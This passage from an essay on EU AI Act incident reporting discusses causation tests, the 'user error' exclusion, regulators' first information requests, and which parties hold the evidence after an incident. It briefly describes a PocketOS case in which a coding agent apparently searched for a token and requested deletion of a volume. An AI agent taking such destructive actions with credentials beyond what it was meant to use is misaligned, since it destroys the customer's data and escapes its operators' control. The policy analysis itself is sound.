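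The draft uses a version of the but-for test that also covers indirect causes, so a customer's bad permissions would not by themselves remove the AI system from the causal chain. But it excludes incidents due to unexpected user errors, which could give a company a legal as well as a commercial reason to prefer the label "user error". It would now be difficult, though, to argue that giving a coding agent too much access is an unexpected error for a developer to make.

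The scope of the reporting duty is still unsettled. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Regulators have at least begun to ask questions. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

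Even a cooperative model developer may know little about the customer's permissions. If it has kept the logs, it can see the text sent to its model and the tool calls the model returned. In a case like PocketOS, these would probably include the search for a token and the request to delete a volume. Railway's records would show the token's scope, and Cursor's settings would show whether the agent needed approval. Only PocketOS would know why the token was in the file where the agent found it. A developer that also makes the scaffold may see more, but it can't see what a cloud provider's token allows.

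Developers have the opposite bias to outside investigators, who can often examine the permissions but not the model. A developer's analysis may describe the model's choice in detail and leave the access as "unknown". The Code partly addresses this by requiring developers to make it easier for customers and other companies to report incidents to them. A developer has a much better chance of judging how much the model contributed if the customer sends it the credential's scope, the approval settings and the state of the backups.
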